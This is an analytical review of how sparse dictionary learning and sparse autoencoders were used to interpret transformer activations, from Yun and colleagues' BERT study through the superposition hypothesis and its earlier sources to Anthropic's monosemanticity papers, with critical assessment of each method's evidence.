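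The zeros in the table at layers 4 and 6 mean that none of the unit-conversion atom's top activations there was a unit conversion. The atom responded to brackets and numbers instead. Yun and colleagues describe this as a pattern developing gradually, which is plausible. But it also means that the same direction represents different things at layers 4 and 10, so a label for an atom in this dictionary is incomplete unless it specifies the layer.

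A better check on a label is to write text that should or should not activate the atom. Yun and colleagues did this for atom 35, which they called "consecutive adjectives". They started from one of its top examples, a description of an album as "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs", and measured the atom's weight at layer 8 after various edits:

| Text | Weight |
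|---|---|
| Original | 9.5 |
| Different admiring adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives, such as "annoying" and "boring" | 8.2 |
| New sentence calling a book "innovative, beautiful and brilliant" | 7.9 |
| Three of the adjectives deleted | 7.8 |
| Neutral words: "natural, smooth, rock, electronic" | 6.2 |
| Three of the adjectives replaced by the unknown-word marker | 5.3 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.0 |

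They conclude that the closer a text is to the pattern, the more active the atom is. The results seem to fit a slightly different pattern from the one in the label. Replacing the adjectives with neutral ones lowered the weight more than deleting three of them, even though replacement left a longer list. The atom seems to respond to opinion as well as grammar, and many of its top examples quote reviews of films and albums. "Adjectives in a critic's verdict" might be a better label. This is only a guess based on eight sentences and one atom, but it shows how much a label can improve when it is tested in a way that could prove it wrong.

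### What they did not test

These experiments all vary the input or read off activations, and none changes an atom's weight inside BERT to measure the effect. Because BERT is trained to predict hidden words, Yun and colleagues could have removed atom 30 from the vector for "left" at layer 4, run the remaining layers, and checked whether the predictions for nearby words changed as if "left" were no longer a verb. Goh had made a similar change to vectors for photographs of faces in 2016. Without such an experiment, the atoms might describe BERT's activations accurately but still differ from the components that later layers use. LIME identifies which words make an atom active but does not show how the atom affects later layers.

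Yun and colleagues also did not systematically compare atoms with individual coordinates or neurons. They state that the coordinates of BERT's vectors are not semantically meaningful, and the importance plots support this indirectly, but no judge rated atoms and coordinates side by side. Word-intrusion tests on word embeddings had already provided a model for such a comparison.

The paper also omits the reconstruction error and the average number of active atoms per vector, so a reader cannot tell how much of BERT's activity the atoms account for. It does not give the share of atoms that made sense, which Zhang and colleagues had reported for their word factors. It also reports no second training run from a different starting point, a check that Arora and colleagues had made on their atoms of discourse. Yun and colleagues acknowledge the risk of "cherry-picking" in the examples, and they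 built a website where readers can browse other atoms.

### How many atoms?

Yun and colleagues' paper is closer to later work on superposition if its dictionary had more than 768 atoms, because they would then have already described a transformer's activations with an overcomplete dictionary. With fewer atoms, their results are compatible with a network that has at most one feature per dimension.

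In their method section, Yun and colleagues state that the number of atoms, $m$, is "typically" larger than the number of dimensions, $d$, so that the representation is overcomplete. No version of the paper gives a value for $m$. Bricken and colleagues, in their 2023 review of earlier work, describe the result as an "undercomplete basis of features", also without giving a number.

The published text doesn't settle which of the two is correct. The appendix shows an atom numbered 386, so there were at least about that many. Training took two days for 200 million FISTA iterations, or nearly a millisecond each, which is enough on that graphics card for several thousand atoms. Chen and Olshausen's earlier project had used 1,000 atoms for 300-dimensional word vectors, which makes an overcomplete dictionary for BERT the more natural guess. Yun and colleagues' own description also deserves more weight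 than a passing remark two years later, but their word "typically" describes usual practice and doesn't report what they trained.

Even a dictionary with more than 768 atoms might not be overcomplete at any single layer, because it covers many layers, and some atoms are active mainly in early layers and others mainly in late ones. A dictionary of 1,000 atoms, for example, could have fewer than 768 in use at each layer. A test of superposition would therefore also need a count of the atoms in use at each layer.

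### Reception before October 2023

In April 2021, soon after the paper's release, the technology news site Synced covered it in *Yann LeCun Team Uses Dictionary Learning To Peek Into Transformers’ Black Boxes*. The article summarised the three levels of atoms and the experiment on "left" without assessing either. The paper appeared in June at a workshop on knowledge extraction from deep learning models. Researchers in word-sense disambiguation later cited it as evidence that sparse codes correspond to word senses.

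A Packt textbook also has a section on the transformer factors of Yun and colleagues. It splits "separate" into components such as "keep apart" and "distinct", following the "apple" example. The textbook defines a transformer factor as an embedding vector that contains contextualised words, which confuses the atoms with the vector they add up to.

*Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, by the blogger credwood, was the most direct attempt to build on the BERT study. At the time, Anthropic had published results of this kind only for toy models, and credwood called the study "the most promising work to date" in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations. The released code was specific to BERT, so credwood adapted it to TransformerLens, a library for studying GPT-style models. Credwood also added an option to learn a dictionary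 from the vectors between a layer's attention step and the rest of the layer. Because attention moves information between tokens, these vectors might help to separate mid-level from high-level atoms automatically.

Credwood also reported details that are easy to miss in the paper. In practice, training used every other layer instead of all of them, which fits the even-numbered layers in the published results. The "sentences" were passages cut to a certain length, often starting and ending mid-sentence. Credwood wondered whether more careful splitting would change the atoms, and whether hiding random words, which suits BERT, makes sense for a GPT-style model.

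This project left these questions unanswered because credwood, an individual who had already done the programming, did not have the computing power to train a dictionary for a GPT model. The training needed two days on a gaming card, which is a small amount of computing for a laboratory.

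## The superposition hypothesis and its earlier sources

Nobody has a list of BERT's true features to check a dictionary against. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, posted in September 2022, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a set of features and training very small networks to store them.

### A network with known features

The input is a vector $x$ of $n$ made-up features. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the input into $h = Wx$, which has only $m < n$ numbers, and then tries to rebuild it with the same weights:

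$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$, written $W_i$, is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$. Training minimises the squared error on each feature, multiplied by an importance that the experimenters set in advance.

In sparse coding terms, $x$ is the sparse code, the columns of $W$ are the atoms, and $h$ is the activation vector. This network maps a sparse code to a dense vector and back, whereas a sparse autoencoder starts and ends with the dense vector.

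In the experiment with five features and two dimensions, superposition appeared in stages as the features became sparser. At 80% sparsity (each feature is zero 80% of the time), the network stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

### Why ReLU and sparsity are both needed

A network with two features and one dimension shows the reason. It can use the dimension for one feature and drop the other, or it can store both in opposite directions, with weights 1 and −1. If it stores both, the input (1, 0) gives $h = 1$, and multiplying by the weights again gives (1, −1). The −1 is interference, a false signal on the second feature. ReLU sets it to zero, so the output matches the input. The input (0, 1) also comes back correctly. But (1, 1) gives $h = 0$, and the network loses both features.

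Suppose both features are equally important and each is present with probability $p = 1 - S$. If the network drops one and always outputs that feature's average value, the loss is the feature's variance, $p/3 - p^2/4$. If it stores both in opposite directions, errors occur only when both are present, and the average loss is $p^2/3$. Storing both gives a lower loss whenever $p$ is below 4/7. At $p = 0.1$, the loss is 0.031 for dropping a feature and 0.003 for storing both. At $p = 1$, the losses are 0.083 and 0.333.

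Without ReLU, each feature always interferes with the other. Even with the best biases, overlapping the features produces exactly twice the loss of dropping one, whatever $p$ is. Shorter weights can reduce the loss from overlapping to that of dropping a feature, but no lower. Sparsity therefore doesn't make overlap worthwhile in a linear network, and ReLU helps too little to make it worthwhile when features are dense.

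Elhage and colleagues explain the general case with a formula for the loss of a linear network, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$:

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\|W_i\|^2\big)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. With ReLU and a single feature active at value 1, each overlap instead adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j+b_j)^2$ to the loss. Negative inner products then add nothing, and a negative bias can cancel small positive ones.

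In a pentagon of unit vectors, one active feature produces the values 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81 before the bias. ReLU removes the negative values. A bias of −0.31 would remove the two false positives but also reduce the true signal to 0.69. Training produced a compromise, with a slightly negative bias and somewhat longer weights.

The best arrangement changed abruptly as the features' sparsity and relative importance varied, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change. They also trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Computing one absolute value normally takes two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so 40 neurons would be enough for only 20 features. When the inputs were sparse enough, the neurons became polysemantic and the network computed the absolute values of more than 40 features, so a network can compute with overlapping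 features as well as store them.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced some of Elhage and colleagues' main results. Redwood also found that the phase changes looked quite different with other activation functions. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### The debt to compressed sensing

Compressed sensing is the mathematics of recovering a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries. In various settings, recovering a vector with $k$ nonzero entries out of $n$ takes on the order of $k \log(n/k)$ measurements. For 10 nonzero entries out of 10,000, that is about 70 measurements, multiplied by a constant, instead of 10,000.

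Elhage and colleagues use this result to derive an upper bound on superposition in their network, treating its dimensions as measurements. If every feature is active with a fixed probability $p$, the number of active features grows with the total number of features. The maximum number of features therefore grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, at roughly $1/(p\log(1/p))$ features per dimension. Reducing $p$ from 1% to 0.1% raises this limit nearly sevenfold.

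The theory had already established that a small space can hold many sparse features. But its algorithms solve an optimisation problem for every input and need a measurement matrix with suitable properties. The toy network learns its own matrix and has only a single layer to recover the features. The experiment added evidence that ordinary training finds a suitable matrix, and that one ReLU layer is enough to recover the features, at least approximately.

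Someone studying a real network sees only $h$ and does not know $W$ either, which makes this a sparse coding problem. Elhage and colleagues called it "relatively standard" but expected its size to make it difficult, because the data for a large language model would be a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens. The main alternative they considered was training models without superposition, which they thought would badly hurt performance.

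### How the credits changed

The web page for *Toy Models of Superposition* still carries its original date of 14 September 2022, but its account of earlier work has changed since the first version. Neither version presents feature superposition as a new idea. In the first, Elhage and colleagues trace it to the attempt to explain polysemantic neurons, for which they cite *Zoom In*, and to *Superposition of many models into one* (2019), by Cheung, Olshausen and others, which is about storing several complete models in one set of weights.

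| Subject | First version | Current web page |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier interpretability papers | had "speculated" about superposition | had "considered" it |
| Earliest source for features | the work on polysemantic neurons | Arora and colleagues, whose idea Goh extended |
| Sparse coding | no dictionary-learning algorithm cited | its own section, citing Olshausen, the method of optimal directions and K-SVD |
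| Later work | none | Sharkey and colleagues' sparse autoencoder |

The first version cites Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper among its 57 references, but only to support the assumption that natural features are sparse. It cites neither Arora and colleagues nor the BERT study by Yun and colleagues. In the current acknowledgements, Elhage and colleagues thank Manjari Narayan and Trenton Bricken, later the first author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, for pointing out "valuable related work we originally missed". The current page is therefore poor evidence of what the team had read in September 2022. Its mention of Sharkey and colleagues must date from December 2022 or later.

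### Smolensky and the older meaning

On the current page, Elhage and colleagues describe Arora and colleagues' work as the earliest reference they know of to superposition in artificial neural networks. The word itself is much older in this field. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, asked how a neural network could represent a structured object such as a string of letters. The string "aba" has "a" in first position, "b" in second and "a" in third. Smolensky gives every letter and every position a vector, multiplies the two vectors to represent a letter in its position, and adds up the results. The adding step follows a general rule for propositions $p$ and $q$ and their vectors $\Psi$:

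$$\Psi(p \text{ and } q) = \Psi(p) + \Psi(q)$$

Smolensky calls this the superpositional representation of conjunction and describes it as the traditional method, so it was not new in 1990 either.

In its older sense, "superposition" means a sum of vectors. To guarantee that different structures have different sums, Smolensky often requires the vectors to be linearly independent. This needs at least as many units as vectors, a restriction Smolensky calls "expensive". The restriction also rules out superposition in the newer sense.

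But Smolensky also considers position vectors that overlap. Reading out the letter in one position with an inner product then returns the right letter plus a share of each of the others. If the position vectors have equal length, each share is the cosine of the angle between that letter's position vector and the one being read. For two vectors 72 degrees apart, the share is 0.31, the same as the interference between neighbours in the pentagon.

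The scheme can also represent structures of unlimited size in a network of fixed size, with accuracy declining gradually as the structures grow. Smolensky had already written in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (1987) that it "saturates gracefully". The 1990 paper also mentions that thresholds can often make retrieval exact in lightly loaded systems of on-off units, which is close to the explanation of why ReLU and sparsity work together.

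Most of the ideas behind the superposition hypothesis had been published by 1990. But Smolensky wanted to design a representation for symbolic structures, while Elhage and colleagues wanted to know what a network would learn when it had more features than dimensions.

Other early work used "superposition" more broadly. *Distributed Representation* (1989), a thesis from the University of Pittsburgh, defines distributed representation as "semantic superposition", meaning that several contents share the same space. Contents can share a space without outnumbering its dimensions. For example, if two neurons represent one feature along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because they are perpendicular.

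Olshausen also co-wrote a 2021 review with Kleyko, Davies and colleagues on vector symbolic architectures, which represent symbols and data structures with high-dimensional vectors. The review calls "computing in superposition" the distinguishing feature of these systems. After readers wrote to them, Elhage and colleagues added a note to the web page acknowledging that many of the core ideas of vector symbolic architectures are closely related to their own.

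Researchers still disagree about what "superposition" means. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, present Smolensky, Arora and colleagues, and Elhage and colleagues as sources of one principle. They show that a vision network's vector for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball is close to the sum of its vectors for the two objects pictured separately. This supports the idea that the network represents combinations by adding vectors, but a network with a dimension for every object could equally produce the same result. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, use "superposition" only when there are more features than dimensions. Wattenberg also co-wrote *Toy Models*.

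The statement about the earliest reference is therefore wrong if it refers to the word "superposition" or to the idea of adding representations. It is easier to defend if it refers to the claim that a trained model's vectors contain more meaningful directions than dimensions. Faruqui and colleagues learned an overcomplete dictionary a year before Arora and colleagues did, but only Arora's group interpreted the atoms as part of the embeddings' structure.

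### Thorpe's coloured shapes

Neuroscientists have a related debate about how many neurons should help represent one thing. Elhage and colleagues borrowed an example from Thorpe's *Local vs. Distributed Coding* (1989) even in the first version of their paper. In the example, a group of on-off neurons has to represent sixteen objects, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one for each object. Another code uses eight, four for the shapes and four for the colours. A dense code uses four and gives each object its own pattern out of the sixteen possible.

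Thorpe placed such codes between the extremes of local and distributed coding. In *Distributed Representations* (May 2023), Olah argued that they differ in two separate respects, composition and superposition. The eight-neuron code uses composition, because it builds each object from an independent shape and colour. The four-neuron code uses superposition, because it represents more objects than it has neurons.

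These strategies compete for the same patterns. Four on-off neurons have sixteen patterns, enough for every combination of four on-off features. The same patterns can instead represent sixteen objects if only one appears at a time, but then no pattern is left for a red circle and a blue square together. A network can mix the two strategies when features are sparse, because most combinations of those features almost never occur and their patterns can be used to represent other features. Olah calls this an informal restatement of a key result in compressed sensing.

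Olah does not claim that the distinction is new, and he asks readers for earlier statements of it. A similar distinction already appears in the 2022 paper, with "decomposability" in place of "composition".

Thorpe's dense code represents more objects than it has neurons, but its patterns can't be added without ambiguity, because turning on the neurons for two objects at once produces a pattern that already stands for a single object. Smolensky's representations can be added, but they are guaranteed to stay distinct only if there are at least as many units as vectors. Superposition in the newer sense combines addition with having more features than units, and the network can tolerate the resulting interference because the features are sparse.

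### What known features add

Elhage and colleagues write that they know of no one who had previously "unambiguously demonstrated" feature superposition in a neural network. The best candidate is the work of Arora and colleagues. The atoms they learned from word embeddings recurred across training runs and helped to identify the senses of words. But nobody knew how many features the embeddings had, so the atoms might have been a convenient description of some other structure. Word vectors that simply fell into clusters could also produce readable atoms.

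Arora and colleagues' artificial words come closer, because the experimenters knew which two words each one combined. However, a shortage of dimensions did not cause the mixing, and no network had to separate the meanings.

In the toy model, the number of features and each feature's direction are known exactly. The output layer has to recover the features from those directions, so the network demonstrably uses them. The claim therefore holds for the newer meaning of "superposition". On the current page, Elhage and colleagues add that the sparse structure is the "ground truth" of their model and not just a useful interpretation after the fact. They may have added this to distinguish their result from the work on embeddings that readers had pointed out to them.

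However, the experiment's design partly determines this result. The network receives each feature as a separate number and is trained to recover each one, whereas a language model receives text and is trained to predict tokens. Elhage and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons in real networks fit their account, but Bricken and colleagues later showed that such neurons can arise without superposition.

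Researchers can also test dictionary learning when they know the features, as Aharon and colleagues had done with random atoms in 2006. An algorithm given only the compressed vectors $h$ should recover the columns of $W$. Sharkey and colleagues ran such a test on artificial data within three months, using a sparse autoencoder.

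## Sparse autoencoders on language models, 2022 to 2024

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted their interim report in December 2022, while they were at Conjecture, an AI safety company. They generated about 15 million artificial activation vectors in 256 dimensions. Each was a weighted sum of, on average, about five of 512 random directions. They made some directions more common than others and some pairs more or less likely to occur together. Then they trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors, using an L1 penalty, and checked whether the learned atoms matched the original directions.

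Their score was the mean max cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between each true feature and the atom closest to it in direction, averaged over all the true features. If the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the atoms are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the highest cosines are 1 and 0.8, and the score is 0.9. Adding an atom to a dictionary never lowers the score, so the score does not penalise spurious atoms.

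The autoencoders recovered the features well with a penalty coefficient between about 0.03 and 0.3 and at least 512 atoms. Scores stayed high with up to about eight times as many atoms as features. The way the score is defined partly explains this, but the result was still useful because nobody can choose exactly the right dictionary size for a real network.

They then tried the method on a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters. Because its true features were unknown, they looked for indirect signs that a dictionary was large enough. The first sign was dead units. They reasoned that units beyond the number of features would have nothing to represent. This suggested about 100,000 features in 256 dimensions. The second sign, based on the training loss, suggested a number nearer 32,000, though they were not confident in that estimate. The third was whether the atoms of one dictionary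 reappeared in larger ones, which had worked on the artificial data but did not work on the transformer.

### Smaller models and replications

In early 2023 the team tried again with a much smaller transformer, whose residual stream had only 16 dimensions. They trained autoencoders on one layer's 64 neurons. *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* "very, very tentatively" puts the number of features between 512 and 1,024. About 600 features seemed easy to label. The plots now looked much more like those for artificial data, and the team suspected that they had severely undertrained the earlier autoencoders.

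In *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge examined a random sample of 31 atoms. They labelled one as the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", and another as Greek letters. They marked six as polysemantic or possibly so. Several others had labels that joined unrelated things, such as the word "parking" and the token "Im".

Conjecture's code was proprietary, so other researchers wrote their own. *[Replication] Conjecture’s Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the results on artificial data with public code and mentions separate replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai. Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs Smith then moved on to a small transformer with 128 neurons per layer. When they compared dictionaries of different sizes, some atoms had nearly identical counterparts in a larger dictionary, while the rest matched no better than random directions would.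 Most atoms in a dictionary of 512 had such counterparts. A dictionary of 2,048 had more matched atoms in total, but most of its atoms were unmatched, and many of those were never active.

The repeated atoms were evidence that the method was finding some stable structure in real activations. Researchers still had to look at examples to judge whether that structure meant anything to a person.

### Scoring explanations automatically

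A dictionary with thousands of atoms is too large for people to label and check by hand. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published a way to automate the work, which they had developed for neurons. Cunningham and colleagues applied it to autoencoder features:

1. Run 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each through the language model, and record the feature's activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10.
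2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations and ask it to explain what the feature responds to.
3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the activation at each token of ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

This correlation is the feature's interpretability score. The first five features in one layer, in arbitrary order, show typical scores. The explanation "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and one about the letter W scored 0.55. The other three scored 0.57, 0.33 and −0.11, for an average of about 0.31. These explanations predict something, but most leave much of a feature's activity unexplained.

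Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied Pythia-70M, a public six-layer model. They trained autoencoders with tied weights on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor. For the main comparison, they used twice as many atoms as dimensions and scored 150 features from each method. In the early layers, the autoencoder features scored far higher than single coordinates, random directions, principal components and independent components. The advantage shrank with depth, with independent component analysis doing about as well by layer 4 and the autoencoder barely ahead in the final layer. One possible reason is that late features are best described by what they make the model predict, which GPT-4 does not see in the scoring procedure.

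Mixing high and random fragments can distort the scores. For example, some coordinates of the residual stream stay high throughout a passage full of numbers. The explanation "numeric values" then gets a good correlation because it separates that passage from random ones, even though it doesn't help predict which tokens within the passage matter. In an interim test on layer 2, single coordinates scored as well as autoencoder features on the mixture, but the features scored higher when high and random fragments were scored separately. For their paper, Cunningham and colleagues repeated the comparison on random fragments only. All scores fell, but the features kept their lead, especially in the early layers.

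They also checked whether the autoencoder had an unfair advantage because its features are active only above a threshold, whereas a principal component is active on half of all possible inputs. Allowing only a fixed number of components to be active at once explained at most a small part of the difference.

Dictionaries with fewer atoms than dimensions were similarly interpretable, though they reconstructed the activations less accurately. A good interpretability score is therefore evidence that the directions are readable, but it provides little evidence about whether the model has more features than dimensions.

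### Finding the features behind one behaviour

Cunningham and colleagues next tested whether the model used the features. They chose indirect object identification, a task researchers had already used to study language models. In a typical sentence, Alice and Bob go to a store, Alice gives a snack to someone, and the model should supply "Bob". An altered version replaces "Bob" with "Vanessa". They measured how much of the model's internal state they had to change before the model treated the first sentence like the second.

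They ran Pythia-410M on both sentences and computed the sparse codes at one of its 24 layers. For a chosen set of features $F$, they then edited the activations at each token of the original sentence:

$$x' = x + \sum_{i\in F}(a_i' - a_i)\,d_i$$

Here $a_i$ is a feature's weight in the original sentence and $a_i'$ is its weight in the altered one. The model's remaining layers then processed the edited activations. An automatic search ranked the features by how much each brought the predictions closer to those for the altered sentence, averaged over 50 examples.

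At the layer they focused on, the researchers had to edit fewer autoencoder features than principal components to bring the predictions equally close to the target, and the edits changed the activations less. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. With the sparsest dictionaries, the researchers could not get the predictions as close to the target, however many features they edited, because the reconstructions left out information.

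This experiment intervened on the model's computation, so it is stronger evidence than the interpretability scores. But it covered only one behaviour and omitted independent component analysis, the alternative that had scored best for interpretability.

Single features also had sensible effects. One feature in Pythia-70M responds mainly to apostrophes, and removing it mostly makes the model less likely to predict "s" next. Two other features respond to apostrophes in contexts like "I'll" and "don't".

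The dictionaries still missed a good deal of the information in the activations. Replacing the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstruction raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, from 25 to 40. When dictionaries were trained on the neurons inside the layers instead of the residual stream, so many units became inactive that there were sometimes fewer remaining features than neurons. The paper later appeared at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, with Robert Huben listed first.

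### A one-layer transformer in detail

Bricken and colleagues used a simpler model and far more data. They trained a one-layer transformer on 100 billion tokens and studied its 512 neurons. Because the model has no later layers, a feature's effect on the next-token prediction is roughly linear, so one can calculate it directly from the weights.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on just over 8 billion activation vectors, drawn without repetition from 40 million passages. At four points in training, the researchers reset dead units, aiming each at an input that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features. They excluded 168 dead features and another 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million, so their findings about typical features describe the remaining 89%.

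Adam Jermyn, one of the team, did the human ratings without knowing which items were features and which were neurons. Many neurons look monosemantic if one sees only the inputs that activate them most, so he rated examples at all activation strengths. He scored 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons, giving each up to 14 points based on his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the tokens that the feature made more likely. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form any hypothesis. The gap is too large for the small sample to explain, although a rater from outside the team would have been better.

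Features also scored higher than neurons when the scoring was automated, with Anthropic's model Claude writing and testing the explanations. However, as a control, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the transformer's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled network's activations. The resulting features had a higher median automated score than those from the original transformer.

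The scrambled network produced many features that responded to exactly one token, such as "file" or "nature", which made them very easy to explain. Among the other features, those from the trained transformer scored higher. Human ratings also favoured the trained transformer. Still, a high automated score can reflect the text that goes into a network rather than anything the network has learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later reported broadly similar quality measures for random and trained transformers across model sizes and layers.

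### Effects on the output

The autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on the predictions the model makes from them. So if a feature that responds to Arabic text also makes the model predict Arabic text, that effect is independent evidence.

Bricken and colleagues closely examined a feature that responded to Arabic script. Text in that script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active. No neuron matched the feature, and the one most correlated with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers set the feature to zero in Arabic passages, the model predicted the Arabic tokens less well. They also fixed features at high values while the model generated text, and the text matched their interpretations of those features.

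To test more features, they gave Claude each feature's explanation and asked whether particular tokens were likely to come next when the feature was active. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. With the shuffled weights, its accuracy was at chance, so this test distinguishes a trained network from a shuffled one, unlike the activation scores.

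Bricken and colleagues also measured how much of the layer's contribution to the model's performance the dictionary preserved. With a dictionary of 4,096 features, replacing the neurons' activations with the reconstruction raised the model's loss 21% as much as setting all the neurons to zero did, so the dictionary recovered 79% of the contribution. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%. They consider these percentages overestimates, because a model performs especially badly when all its neurons are suddenly set to zero. A transformer trained from scratch with far fewer neurons could reach similar figures.

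### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries often had several narrow features where smaller ones had a single broad feature. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. Their clearest example is base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and symbols. The dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, the dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

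One of the three features responded more to letters and another to digits, though all three had looked like duplicates at first. This distinction helps prediction because the tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, joins neighbouring digits, so the token after a single-digit token cannot begin with a digit. The third feature responded to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text, a distinction nobody had been looking for.

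Features at one dictionary size may both split and merge at the next, so they do not form a neat tree. One of the larger dictionaries had more than a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues suggest that there may be an ideal set of very specific features, which small dictionaries summarise. If so, the exact size would matter less, since each dictionary would describe the model at a different resolution.

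But the L1 penalty could also produce such features by itself. Suppose the model represents "the" and "physics text" as two perpendicular directions of length one, both with weight 1. With a separate atom for each direction, the penalty is 2. A single atom pointing halfway between them can reconstruct the same vector with a weight of only 1.41, so the autoencoder can lower its loss by learning "the in physics text" if the combination is common enough. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may favor such combined features too strongly. But they expect some of the specific features to be real, because a model that only added the predictions for "the" to those for physics could not make sharp predictions about the nouns that follow "the" in a physics paper.

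### The same features in another model

To test whether the features were accidents of one training run, Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random start and learned a dictionary for it. They then matched each feature of the first model with the feature of the second whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over about 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons.

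The Arabic feature had a correlation of 0.91 with its counterpart, and a feature for DNA sequences had a correlation of 0.92 with its own. The comparison of medians somewhat favors the features, because each had 4,096 candidates for its best match and each neuron had only 512. The two models also process the same kind of text, and two features that respond to the same token will correlate strongly however the models use them. The result is good evidence that dictionary learning finds repeatable features, but weaker evidence that both models compute in the same way.

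### Was classical dictionary learning "too strong"?

Bricken and colleagues tried several classical algorithms before choosing the sparse autoencoder, and they give two reasons for the choice. The first is that it scales better, because a trained encoder is much faster than iterative inference. Speed mattered because they believed that covering the features of a model trained on varied text would take a very large dataset, and they did keep finding rarer features as they enlarged the dictionary.

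Their second reason is that iterative algorithms might be "too strong", recovering features that the activations mathematically contain but the model itself cannot access. Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, so a neural network certainly isn't doing it. A sparse autoencoder's encoder closely resembles a layer of neurons in a transformer, so it should recover features about as well as the model can.

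The worry is reasonable, but the argument for it has several gaps. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and L1 minimisation is efficient when the codes are sparse enough. Gregor and LeCun's LISTA came fairly close to L1 solutions in a few steps, so a transformer with dozens of layers might be able to carry out a similar calculation. In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, by contrast, only a linear map, a rescaling step and the conversion to probabilities come after the neurons, so even a simple ReLU encoder can pick out features in a way that the rest of the model cannot.

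A model also doesn't need to read off a feature's weight in order to use the feature. If $U$ stands for the linear map that follows the neurons, then, leaving out the bias and the error,

$$Ux = \sum_i a_i\,U d_i$$

Each feature contributes to the output in proportion to its weight, although no part of the model calculates that weight separately. Whether an encoder can extract a feature is a separate question from whether the model uses it. In the shuffled network, for example, a weak encoder found many readable features that the network had learned no use for.

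Strong algorithms can still cause problems. Bricken and colleagues report "significant issues with overfitting" in classical methods, without giving figures. The matching-pursuit autoencoder in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark instead exploited accidental overlaps between features, which is different from uncovering real features that the model cannot reach.

The second reason is therefore a plausible guess about which method will work better, but it does not guarantee that the method finds features the model itself uses. Testing a feature's effect on the output is a more direct check, and it works equally well for an atom from K-SVD, FISTA or an autoencoder.

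### Millions of features

Bricken and colleagues regarded applying sparse autoencoders to larger models as mainly an engineering problem. They estimated that an autoencoder with 100 features for each neuron in a 10,000-neuron layer would have about 20 billion parameters and might cost more to train than the language model.

Seven months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, reported results for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic was then offering to the public. They used the residual stream halfway through the model. It is smaller than the layers of neurons, which makes training cheaper, and they expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features. They trained three autoencoders with an L1 penalty:

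| Features | Share dead | Features still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

A feature counted as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so some dead features may only have been very rare. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Anthropic did not disclose the model's size, so outsiders cannot calculate the number of features per dimension.

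Training at this scale took too much compute for trial and error. The compute required is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, and Templeton and colleagues ran smaller experiments to find the best balance between the two. As compute increased, the lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power law, and the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used these trends to plan the largest run. The loss combines reconstruction error with the sparsity penalty, and they call it a useful but imperfect proxy for interpretability.

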